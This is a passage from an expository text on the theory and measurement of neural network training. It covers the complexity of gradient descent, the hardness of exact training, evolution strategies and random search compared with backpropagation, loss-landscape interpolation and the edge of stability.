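*The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to find a point where gradient descent stops when the parameters must stay within a bounded region. This problem belongs to PLS because the loss falls along the way. A stopping point is also a fixed point, meaning that the next step leaves it where it is, so the problem belongs to a second class, PPAD, which covers the search for fixed points of continuous functions. The standard PPAD problem involves a huge collection of one-way paths. Given the start of one path and a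 way to look up what comes before and after any point, one must find another end. Another end must exist because a path that begins must finish somewhere, but it may be exponentially far away.

In 2011 Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined a third class, CLS, for local search over continuous spaces. It lies within the overlap of PLS and PPAD, and they conjectured that it was smaller than the overlap. Fearnley and colleagues proved that the two are equal (CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS) by showing that finding a stopping point of gradient descent is as hard as any problem in the overlap, even with only two parameters, each between 0 and 1.

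In their proof, Fearnley and colleagues draw the paths of a PPAD problem on a square, as channels along which a function rises or falls. The function has stopping points at the ends of paths, which solve the PPAD problem, but also wherever a rising channel meets a falling one. They hide each of these unwanted points in a labyrinth, so that finding it requires solving a PLS problem. Finding any stopping point therefore means solving either the PPAD problem or a PLS problem, and both are thought to be hard.

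The theorem applies only at exponentially fine precision. Fearnley and colleagues point out that gradient descent solves the problem in polynomial time at coarser precision, even with many parameters. Convexity matters here, because exponentially fine precision is feasible in a convex problem. But developers don't need a gradient that is zero to hundreds of decimal places, so the theorem gives little reason to expect trouble in training.

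Hollender and Zampetakis remove the boundary and find that the problem becomes PLS-complete, and so probably harder. With a boundary, a point also counts as a solution if the only way to improve is to leave the region. They also cite a lower bound for losses with more than about 1/ε² parameters, where any method that uses only loss values and gradients needs on the order of 1/ε² steps in the worst case. Gradient descent is therefore about as fast as such a method can be.

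These results all assume a smooth loss, which ReLU networks don't have. Without smoothness, getting near a point with a small gradient can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, according to *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Kornowski, 2026). Researchers have therefore adopted an easier target, a point where some weighted average of the gradients within distance δ of it is shorter than ε. Existing algorithms reach such a point in about 1/(δε³) steps regardless of the number of parameters, and Kornowski proves that essentially no gradient-based method can do better in the worst case.

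### Fitting a network exactly

A stationary point may still have a high loss, so other theorems concern how hard it is to find the best weights. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) is about a network with two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights fit a given set of examples.

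The proof translates a known NP-complete problem into training data. The problem is to divide a set into two parts so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one part. If the set is {1, 2, 3} and the listed subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, we can put 2 in one part and 1 and 3 in the other. Blum and Rivest turn each member of the set into a negative example (100, 010 and 001) and each listed subset into a positive one (110 and 011), and add 000 as another positive example.

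Each hidden unit corresponds to a plane in this space. Together, the two planes must separate the negative examples from 000 without separating any positive ones from it. A plane that separates both 100 and 010 from 000 also separates 110, so no plane can separate all the members of a listed subset from 000. Weights that fit the data therefore give a valid division. Six more examples rule out other ways for the output unit to combine the two planes.

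Blum and Rivest warn that a different network or input encoding might make the same data easy. In their example, training a variant of their network with a different output unit is also NP-complete. Yet a single threshold unit can fit any data the variant can, if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 such products, and linear programming finds the unit's weights in polynomial time. Because the hardness depends on both the data and the architecture, failure with one architecture needn't mean that the data are hard to learn.

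*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) showed that exact training with continuous outputs is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Such problems are called ∃ℝ-complete, and most researchers believe they are harder than NP-complete ones. The proof relied on unusual architectures, but *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. On some datasets of whole numbers, every perfect fit requires irrational weights.

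Computers can't store irrational weights exactly, so *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) limits the number of digits per weight and shows that training ReLU networks is then NP-complete. Even with this limit, training is harder than that for deep networks whose units apply polynomials, such as squaring. In the worst case, even finding the sign of one entry of their gradient is intractable. Repeated squaring can double the number of digits at every layer, and the low digits can encode hard calculations.

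The hard cases also need networks that are small relative to their data. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that a network with more hidden units than examples can always fit them, unless two examples contradict each other. In *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026) give an exact polynomial-time training algorithm for ReLU networks of any fixed size in which each hidden unit feeds at most one other unit. They also show how to replace any fixed-size ReLU architecture with a larger one that can compute at least as much and can be trained to the optimum in polynomial time. But the exponent of the polynomial depends on the size of the network, so neither method is practical for large networks.

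### A bad local minimum from five data points

The hardness theorems show that some datasets defeat every fast algorithm, assuming that P and NP differ. For gradient descent, much simpler examples will do. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, give one with a single ReLU unit. The network outputs v·max(0, wx + b) + c, and the loss is the sum of squared errors on five points:

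| x | Target | Output at the local minimum | Output at a better setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The local minimum has w = 1, b = −3, v = 1 and c = 0. It fits the first three points perfectly and misses each of the other two by 3, for a loss of 18. Small changes to w, b or v don't affect those two errors, because the unit's output there is zero. Raising c reduces one of the errors and increases the other. The better setting, w = −7, b = −4, v = 1 and c = 0, has a loss of 14. To get there, the unit has to stop responding to large values of x and respond to negative ones instead, and the loss rises along the way. Gradient descent with small steps settles at a loss of 18 if it starts close enough to the local minimum.

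This example doesn't show how often a random start ends badly, but Świrszcz and colleagues measured that on another constructed dataset, with four points and two classes. Gradient descent reached a perfect fit from 16% of random starts with two hidden ReLU units, and from 86% with seven. Adam, a popular adaptive method, did worse, at 7% and 69% respectively.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Practitioners may doubt that these results concern them, because nobody trains a network on data that an adversary designed to defeat it. Experience with other local searches supports this view. The Lin–Kernighan heuristic is one of the most successful methods for the travelling-salesman problem, yet finding a local optimum for one variant of it is PLS-complete. *Worst Case and Probabilistic Analysis* notes the "sharp contrast to the experimental results". Bertschinger and colleagues give a similar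 example, the art gallery problem of finding the fewest guards who can watch a whole building. It is ∃ℝ-complete, but heuristics solve it well in practice.

Świrszcz and colleagues also found bad local minima surprisingly hard to construct for networks with sigmoid units, which use a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU. The networks kept escaping the traps. Eventually they fixed the weights and used gradient descent to move the data points until those weights became a stationary point. The datasets that worked depended on precise ratios of the distances between points, which suggests that such traps are rare for this kind of network. But these networks had only two hidden units, so the experiment is weak evidence about large ones.

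A theorem about typical cases needs a definition of "typical". For 2-opt, one can assume that the cities have random positions. Even the smallest improvement is then usually large enough to keep the expected number of steps polynomial. Another approach, the subject of *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022), lets an adversary choose the instance and then adds a little random noise to its numbers. If the search is fast on average over the noise, slow instances must be rare even near the worst ones.

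Defining "typical" is harder for neural networks. The spin-glass argument described earlier was a theorem about typical losses, but it used random coefficients, which real losses don't have. Other theorems are about inputs that follow a bell curve in every direction, which photographs and English sentences don't do. A realistic definition would need to cover the data, the architecture and the starting weights together, and nobody knows how to write one down for text.

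The hardness theorems show that, unless P equals NP, no fast training method can find the best weights for every dataset and architecture. Any guarantee that a fast method will find them must therefore restrict the datasets or the architectures, as the theorems for very wide networks do. But the hardness theorems apply to every algorithm, so they aren't evidence against gradient descent in particular. They also don't refute a theory that aims only to predict average behaviour, which is what Simon and colleagues propose. For now, the evidence that training on text typically succeeds comes from past runs.

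## What the gradient adds to trial and error

Almost all of those past runs used the gradient. Researchers have tried replacing it with random guesses, for either a late stage of training or all of it, to find out how much of the runs' success it explains. The gradient makes training faster, but it may also affect which network training produces, since many settings of the weights can fit the same data. If random guessing found equally good networks but took a billion times as long, the gradient would explain the speed of training but not the quality of the networks.

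### Every slope for the price of three runs

We could find the slope of the loss for one parameter by nudging that parameter, running the network again and measuring how much the loss changes. Doing this for a billion parameters would take a billion extra runs. Backpropagation, the method developers use, finds all billion slopes with about as much computation as three runs.

Backpropagation saves work because the slopes share most of their calculation. For example, the network with two weights in a row has the loss (vw − 1)². If w = 2 and v = 3, an input of 1 gives a hidden value h = 2, an output of 6 and a loss of 25. The backward calculation starts at the output, where the loss changes at a rate of 2 × (6 − 1) = 10. The output is v × h, so the slope for v is 10 × h = 20 and the slope for h is 10 × v = 30. Since h is w times the input, the slope for w is 30 × 1 = 30. If many more weights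 fed into h, all their slopes could be calculated from the same 30, without running the later part of the network again.

In the forward pass, each weight in a large network takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. In the backward pass it takes part in two of each, one pair to compute its own slope and one to pass a slope to the layer before. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) uses the resulting standard estimate of 2PL operations forward and 4PL backward, for a network with P parameters and a text of L tokens. The ratio is the same for ten parameters or ten billion. The main drawback is memory, because the computer has to store intermediate values such as h until the backward pass needs them.

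### Progress in a random direction

Suppose a search has no information about slopes and picks a direction at random. We can describe the direction by d numbers, one for each parameter, whose squares add up to 1. A random choice favours no parameter, so each square averages 1/d. This is still true if we rotate the axes so that one points along the gradient. The number for that axis is the cosine of the angle between the random direction and the gradient, so the squared cosine also averages 1/d. With a billion parameters, a typical cosine is 1/√10⁹, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which puts the random direction about two thousandths of a degree from perpendicular to the gradient.

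To work out the loss of progress, assume again that the curvature is at most β. Write g for the gradient and φ for the angle. A step of length s in the random direction, taken whichever way leads downhill, lowers the loss by at least

s‖g‖|cos φ| − βs²/2.

The best step length is ‖g‖|cos φ|/β, and the loss then falls by at least

‖g‖² cos²φ/(2β).

For a step along the gradient, cos²φ is 1 and this bound is the descent lemma. For a random direction, cos²φ averages 1/d, so in a network with a billion parameters, a billion random steps guarantee about as much progress as one gradient step. Measuring the slope in one random direction takes two runs of the network, while computing the whole gradient takes the equivalent of three, so random search needs several hundred million times as much computation. SGD gains this factor by, in Cotra's phrase, trying every direction at once, and faster hardware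 alone could hardly make up for it.

But the calculation assumes that the loss curves equally sharply in every direction. Suppose instead that it curves by β in 100 directions and is flat in all the others. Only a tiny part of a random step lies in those 100 directions, so the step can be much longer before it overshoots. The curvature along a random direction is about 100β/d. If we use this in place of β, d cancels, and a random step reduces the loss by about 1/100 as much as a gradient step. The number of steps random search needs then depends on the number of directions in which the loss curves, known as its effective dimension, and hardly at all on the number of parameters.

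There are signs that the effective dimension is low when developers fine-tune a language model, which means further training a pretrained model (one already trained on a large amount of text) for a particular task. Gan and Isola cite evidence that fine-tuning often works even when the weights can move only within a small random subspace, and a case in which researchers taught a model mathematical reasoning by changing 13 parameters.

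### Evolution strategies on language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters without backpropagation. Evolution strategies, the family of methods they used, make N copies of the current model, add different random noise to all the weights of each copy, and score the copies on the task. The model then moves by

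(α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N),

where εᵢ is the noise for copy i before scaling by a noise level σ, α sets the step size, and Zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which the copy's score differs from the average. Noise that gave an above-average score counts positively, and noise that gave a below-average score counts negatively.

Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million parameters. Qiu and colleagues used 30. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which a player must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use backpropagation. These are the percentages of puzzles solved:

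| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All methods evaluated the same number of training samples. Qiu and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters of PPO and GRPO separately for each model but used one setting throughout for evolution strategies.

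This result is weaker evidence against the gradient than it looks, because PPO and GRPO don't have the gradient of the score either. An answer is right or wrong, so the score has no useful slope for backpropagation to follow. These methods have the model produce several answers, then use backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. The experiment therefore compares trial and error over weights with trial and error over answers. In pretraining, by contrast, the text supplies the correct next token, so backpropagation gives the slope of the loss directly.

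The large lead also seems to be specific to Countdown. In a later comparison by Gan and Isola (Gan worked on both papers), evolution strategies scored 85.8% on school maths problems with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and GRPO scored 83.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, PPO scored 88.4% and evolution strategies scored 87.2%.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) investigates how 30 copies can be enough. It reports that for most of a run on Sudoku or Countdown, every copy does worse than the model it came from, yet the model keeps improving. So the method can't be working by finding a better copy and moving towards it.

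Their explanation starts from random perturbations in so many dimensions all having almost the same length. Each copy therefore loses about the same amount to curvature, and the differences between the copies' scores still reflect the slope. If the model scores 80% and two copies score 70% and 74%, both perturbations lowered the score, but the comparison still suggests that the second direction is better. Dailey and colleagues confirmed that perturbations that scored relatively well at a large size tended to do so at a small size.

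The weighted sum does much less harm than a single perturbation. If the score changes linearly with the weights, the update moves the model by α along the gradient on average, and by α√((d − 1)/N) at right angles to it. For 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times as large as the useful movement. But with the settings that Dailey and colleagues used (σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005), the update is only about 7.6 units long, while each perturbed copy is about 84 units away from the model. The damage from curvature grows roughly with the square of the distance, so it is about 120 times smaller for the update than for a copy. The update's movement along the gradient is half the typical size for a copy, and on average it is in the right direction.

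They also tried less noise. Some copies did then beat the model, but progress was much slower. Moving only in the direction of the best copy worked, but not as well as using the weighted sum.

So on these tasks, evolution strategies seem to follow the gradient, but very noisily. There is also theoretical support for this view in the case of EGGROLL, a more efficient variant from *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) that uses noise of a simpler form. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove that if the objective is quadratic, the average EGGROLL update matches the gradient exactly. Their experiments cover models with up to 14 billion parameters. The success of these methods is evidence that fine-tuning can tolerate a very poor estimate of the gradient, as we would expect if the effective dimension is low.

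### Guessing once, near pretrained weights

Gan and Isola went further and removed the repeated steps. Their method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, adds random noise to each once, and tests them on 200 training examples. The best 50 then answer new questions by majority vote. With equal computation for training, it often matched or beat the standard methods. These are some of its scores, in per cent:

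| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt | Evolution strategies with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, Countdown | 10.0 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen 3B, school maths | 79.8 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Qwen 3B, chemistry | 38.5 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct, Countdown | 64.8 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
| OLMo 7B base, programming | 29.1 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 40.5 | 56.8 |

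Voting accounts for part of this. The best single copy does substantially worse than the 50 together. When evolution strategies also get 50 votes, they slightly outperform RandOpt on both maths tasks with the Qwen model. On chemistry and programming, RandOpt does much worse than methods that take many steps.

Still, it is surprising that guessing works at all, which Gan and Isola attribute to the number of good settings near the pretrained weights. They made 500 perturbed copies of each of several Qwen models of different sizes and counted how many did at least as well as the original on school maths. The share rose from 0% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 64% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The copies were mostly specialists, and those that did best on one task tended to get worse at others.

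Some of RandOpt's improvement is superficial. With the 3-billion-parameter model and strict marking, 19.0 percentage points of RandOpt's score on school maths came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead adds fixed random numbers to the scores the model gives each possible next token. Selecting the best of the resulting variants and letting them vote also improves performance substantially on specialised tasks. RandOpt's scores are therefore weak evidence for useful settings near the pretrained weights, though such settings may still exist.

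Random search also looks less effective when its results are checked on new data. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models, with 300 perturbations at each of several noise levels, and kept the best 20. On average, only a fifth of these still improved school maths on questions not used in the selection, and in six models none did. The paper also searched for nine other behaviours. Only a narrow range of weights could produce three of them, and the search found none of those three in any model.

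### Starting from scratch

When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to models without pretraining, scores stayed near zero at every model size. RandOpt also failed on a pretrained GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters. They reproduced the contrast between models with and without pretraining in a small network that learns to continue simple curves. Without pretraining, none of 1,000 randomly perturbed networks continued a test line well. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, waves and steps, the perturbed networks continued the line in many different ways, some of them correct.

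A rough calculation shows why guessing needs such a good starting point. As Peleg and Hein point out in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), a random function fits n yes-or-no labels with probability 1/2ⁿ. For twelve labels that is one chance in 4,096, so 5,000 guesses are about enough to get all twelve right. This may be enough to pick out a better answer format from those a pretrained model can already produce, but it isn't enough to learn a vocabulary, let alone a language. The evidence for low effective dimension also comes from fine-tuning, where the model has little left to learn, whereas pretraining has to teach it everything.

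Evolution strategies do better than single guesses when training from scratch, because they can add up small gains over many steps. Dailey and colleagues trained a network of 60,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using 16 copies of the network at each step. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* reports pretraining a small language model that predicts text one character at a time. The model has six layers of width 256 and uses only 8-bit integers, which suit gradient descent poorly because they can't change by very small amounts. Training it with two copies per step did significantly worse than using larger populations on the same data. These experiments show that a search without backpropagation can train a network from scratch, but both networks are tiny compared with current language models.

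### Which solution the search finds

The experiments so far mainly compared random search with the gradient on speed and score. But two methods can reach the same score with different networks. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. One setting of evolution strategies and one of GRPO earned almost the same reward, 0.919 and 0.911, but by a standard measure the GRPO model's answers had drifted about twice as far from the original model's. With a weak penalty on drift, or none, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, while evolution strategies did not, even without a penalty. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also finds that the two methods can match in accuracy while changing the weights differently.

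A purer test gives random search as much time as it needs and compares only the results. In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a procedure they called guess-and-check. They drew all the weights of a small network at random and redrew them all until the network made no mistakes on the training data. They then compared its accuracy on unseen data with that of networks trained by SGD. Guess-and-check does not use the gradient, and it does not favour any of the networks that fit the training data over the others.

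Trial and error is feasible only with very little training data, where Chiang and colleagues found that its accuracy was comparable to SGD's. They also showed that fitting the training data doesn't guarantee good test accuracy, by deliberately training networks on a toy problem to fit all 11 training examples and fail on five test examples. Ordinary training doesn't seem to find such networks.

These results led to the volume hypothesis, the hypothesis that among all the weights that fit the training data, those that also do well on unseen data take up far more volume than those that don't. Almost any method that fits the training data would then find a good network. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to the architecture, because the result disappears with an architecture designed to have no bias toward simple functions.

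Peleg and Hein found confounding factors in the original design. When they repeated the comparison, guess-and-check did worse than gradient descent. The gap was largest for wide networks, because extra width improved the networks that gradient descent found but not the ones found by guessing.

### What happens as networks get wider or deeper

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) settled the question for a simplified problem, matrix factorisation. As with the film ratings earlier, the task is to recover a table from too few measurements. Suppose the first row of a table is 1, 2 and the second row is 3 followed by an unknown number. If the second row must be a multiple of the first, the unknown number is 6. Such a table has rank one. The "network" is a product of matrices, possibly with nonlinear functions in between, and it generalises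 if it gets the unmeasured part right.

Their first theorem shows that as the width grows, guess-and-check becomes no better than drawing a single random network and ignoring the data. Each entry in a product of wide random matrices is a sum of many random terms. As the width increases, the entries behave more and more like independent draws from a bell curve, so in the limit the three known numbers give no information about the fourth. If the weights are also drawn from a bell curve, the difference from pure chance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width. An earlier theorem guarantees that in the two-layer linear case, gradient descent started from very small random weights recovers the table with probability approaching 1 as the width grows. In this case, the gradient determines the quality of the result as well as the speed.

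They prove the opposite for increasing depth. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, and this imbalance grows with each extra matrix until the product is close to rank one. If the true table has rank one, a deep random network that fits the measurements will very probably predict the remaining entries correctly too. The probability that it doesn't falls at least as fast as one over the number of layers. The theorem covers only linear networks with rescaled weights, and it assumes the true table has the rank-one structure that deep random products approach, so it doesn't show that depth makes guessing work in general.

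Alexander and colleagues checked both results on five-by-five tables, with 15 measurements for the 25 entries. With linear or tanh units, gradient descent did well at every width and depth they tried, while guess-and-check got worse with width and better with depth. They couldn't test ReLU because random ReLU networks hardly ever fitted the data, and their theorem on width doesn't cover ReLU. The theorem also assumes that how closely the network must fit the measurements is fixed in advance. A much stricter requirement might make guess-and-check work well at any given width.

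A newer theorem does cover ReLU and is more favourable to guessing. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers a network of width W and depth D whose weights are chosen uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d could explain the data, the large network's error rate on unseen data is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is because a small network can be embedded in a large one in a huge number of ways, so the weight settings that make the large network behave like the small one take up a lot of volume.

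For example, a network of width 1,000 and depth 10 has more than 9 million weights. If a network of width 10 and depth 3 explains the data, wdWD is 300,000, so the limit becomes informative at several hundred thousand examples, far fewer than the number of weights. But for a fixed amount of data the limit gets worse as W grows, which is consistent with the theorem of Alexander and colleagues, who keep the data fixed and increase the width. Whether guessing would find good networks may therefore depend on how much data there is for a given width, and neither theorem determines whether it would for a transformer trained on text.

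Even if the volume hypothesis holds for such models, training them would still need the gradient because random guessing would be too slow. If a guess has a 1/2ⁿ chance of fitting n yes-or-no labels, fitting 60 labels would take about 10¹⁸ guesses.

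## What measurements of real training show

Researchers can calculate the loss at any setting of a network's weights and estimate how sharply the loss curves there. They have used these measurements to look for the obstacles that make non-convex problems hard, and to check whether the loss falls as theory predicts. Some results support the view that training is a local search, and others show more regularity than that view suggests.

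### The straight line from start to finish

In the early 2010s many researchers still feared that poor local minima would trap gradient descent. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, looked for signs of this with a simple test. They took a network's initial weights θ₀ and its final weights θ_T, and calculated the loss at a series of points on the straight line between them:

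(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_T, with α going from 0 to 1.

In "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems" (2015), Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe measured the loss along a straight line from a network's initial weights to its trained weights. Halfway along this line, every weight is the average of its initial and final values. They tested seven models known to perform well, including classifiers of handwritten digits, a convolutional network for photographs and a recurrent language model. In most cases, the loss fell all the way along the line. The convolutional network had one low barrier near the start, and a generative model had a poor local minimum on the line, which SGD had gone around. They concluded that the tasks "are relatively easy to optimize", and that anyone who knew the right direction could train such a network with a coarse search along one line.

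The loss (vw − 1)², from the network with two weights in a row, shows the same pattern. If a run starts at v = w = 0.1 and finishes at v = w = 1, the loss along the straight line between these points falls from 0.98 to 0.56 at v = w = 0.5, and then to 0. But v = w = −1 is an equally good solution, and the line between the two solutions passes through v = w = 0, where the loss is 1. Goodfellow and colleagues found similar barriers between real networks trained from different seeds.

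A serious weakness of the test is that a run can pass it and end in a worse minimum than a run that fails it. In the loss with two valleys, the run from θ = 0.5 ends in the shallower valley, at θ = 1, but passes the test because the loss falls all the way along the line from 0.5 to 1. The run from θ = 1.5 with a learning rate of 0.6 jumps over the hump and, if we then lower the rate, ends at the global minimum, at θ = −2. It fails the test because the line from 1.5 to −2 goes down into the shallower valley and back up over the hump.

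Something similar happens in real networks. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, trained many small image classifiers and kept those that reached a training loss below 0.1. The table gives the share of these networks whose loss rose somewhere along the line. Batch normalisation is a common component that rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread over the minibatch.

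| Method | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| SGD with batch normalisation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Adam | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Adam with batch normalisation | 17% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

A dash means that no network reached the required loss, and some of the other entries are based on only four networks. Still, barriers were clearly common with large learning rates, Adam and batch normalisation, all of which practitioners use routinely. The networks with barriers trained without much difficulty, and Lucas and colleagues found no clear connection between barriers and performance on unseen data. They also drew lines to the same final weights from random starting points that the run had never visited, and these lines looked much like the original one. We can therefore infer little from a smooth line about what a run encountered during training.

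Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, changed one aspect of training at a time and recorded both the loss along the straight line from initial to final weights and the accuracy on unseen images. Training on less data lowered or removed the barriers, or rises in loss, along the line but reduced accuracy, while adding layers raised the barriers for individual parts of the network and improved accuracy. When they restarted training from the top of a barrier, the network learned faster and ended up more accurate than one trained from the usual random start.

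In modern image networks, the loss often stays at the level of random guessing for most of the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones, and drops only near the end. This flat stretch may only reflect how layers combine, rather than a plateau that is difficult for training. If a ten-layer network starts with weights close to zero, then halfway along the line each weight is about half its final value, and a product of ten weights is about a thousandth of its final value. A bias (a constant that a layer adds to its output) in the last layer is still half its final value, so the network gives nearly the same answer to every input. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) proves for a simplified model that biases can cause the flat stretch in this way.

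The straight-line test is therefore weak evidence that training is easy. But it does count against the old fear that every run has to avoid many poor local minima, at least for the well-tuned networks that Goodfellow and colleagues chose.

### Where separate runs end up

The line from start to finish also doesn't show the path that training takes. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, tracked this path for a convolutional digit classifier with 819,557 parameters. He started five runs from the same initial weights and gave each the training examples in a different order. The runs moved apart, and all pairs of final networks were about equally far apart. The same happened when he first trained one network for ten passes through the data, to about 1% training error, and then continued training five copies of it. The weights kept moving long after the training error had reached zero, so the runs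 hadn't stopped at a particular minimum.

Lipton concluded that the loss is non-convex even around a partly trained network. Distances alone can't establish this, because runs on a convex loss with a wide, flat bottom could also end far apart. One has to measure the loss between two networks to find out whether they lie in separate valleys.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, did this using instability analysis. They make two copies of a network at some point in training, finish training each with a different data order, and measure the error along the straight line between the two results. If the error hardly rises above its level at the ends, the two networks are linearly mode connected. Repeating this with copies made at different times shows when the data order stops determining which region a run ends in. According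 to *Model Merging* (2026), this happens early in training for standard image classifiers. Lipton's copies may therefore have drifted apart within a single region.

This moment also matters for pruning, which removes most of a network's weights. Frankle and colleagues found that the sparsest networks their pruning method produces can reach full accuracy only if the full network has already become stable in this sense.

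In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made extremely small changes to the weights of otherwise identical training runs. Changes during an initial "chaotic" phase reliably sent the runs to different minima, but the effect faded rapidly as training went on. They also compared the networks after matching up equivalent hidden units, since the order of these units doesn't affect the function the network computes.

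These results support the local-search view for the start of training, when chance determines which region the run enters and then stays in. If a network fails to learn a task, training it again from a second seed is therefore more informative than restarting the same run from a late point. A different region needn't be worse, though. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that the solutions they found reflected different ways of breaking the same symmetry and did not differ much in quality.

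"Separate valleys" can also be a misleading description, because a straight line isn't the only route between two networks. For the loss (vw − 1)², the settings v = w = 1 and v = 4, w = 0.25 both give zero. The loss at their midpoint, v = 2.5, w = 0.625, is about 0.32, but the curve vw = 1 connects them at zero loss. Vlaar and Frankle cite work that found such curved paths, with nearly constant low loss, between real networks trained from different random starts. They also mention an experiment in which two copies of an image classifier ended with no barrier between them if they started from the same pretrained weights, but with a barrier if they started from the same random weights.

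### Training at the edge of stability

Another set of experiments concerns the size of the steps training takes. On a quadratic loss, such as the earlier saddle-point example, each step multiplies the displacement x from the stationary point by 1 − ηS in a direction with positive curvature S. If S is below 2/η, this factor lies between −1 and 1, and x shrinks. If S is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and grows. For example, when S is 20, a learning rate η of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8, and x shrinks to about a tenth of its original size in ten steps. A learning rate of 0.11 gives a factor of −1.2, and x grows to about six times its original size in ten steps.

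The run therefore diverges if the largest curvature, known as the sharpness, exceeds 2/η. The inequality behind the descent lemma likewise guarantees a lower loss only if the curvature stays below 2/η.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured the sharpness during training in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). They calculated every gradient on the whole training set to remove minibatch noise. One experiment used a small network, 5,000 photographs and a learning rate of 0.01, for which 2/η is 200. The sharpness rose steadily to 200. The weights then began to oscillate more and more widely, as the calculation predicts, and after about 200 more steps the loss jumped.

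The run would have diverged on the quadratic loss, but on the network the loss soon began falling again, with many small rises on the way, and the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above it. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. They found it in eleven types of network trained on the same photographs and in a transformer trained to predict text. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through one run, the sharpness immediately began to climb again, until it reached 300.

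Smaller steps would avoid the edge but make training far too slow. In VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness would climb from about 6 to more than 2,200 if the steps were extremely small. Staying below the limit throughout would therefore require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a rate of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps.

The standard convergence proofs therefore don't apply at the learning rates that people use. They assume that the curvature is small enough for the step size, but in experiments it rises during training until it is too large. It rises less in very wide networks, which are the ones the strongest theorems cover.

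This supports the premise that no guarantee covers real training, but it doesn't make training irregular. In many of these runs, the learning rate alone predicts the sharpness to within a few per cent. Simon and colleagues count the edge of stability among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, which they compare with Hooke's law for springs. The law is weaker for ordinary SGD, where the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value, though larger learning rates and smaller minibatches do lead to lower sharpness.

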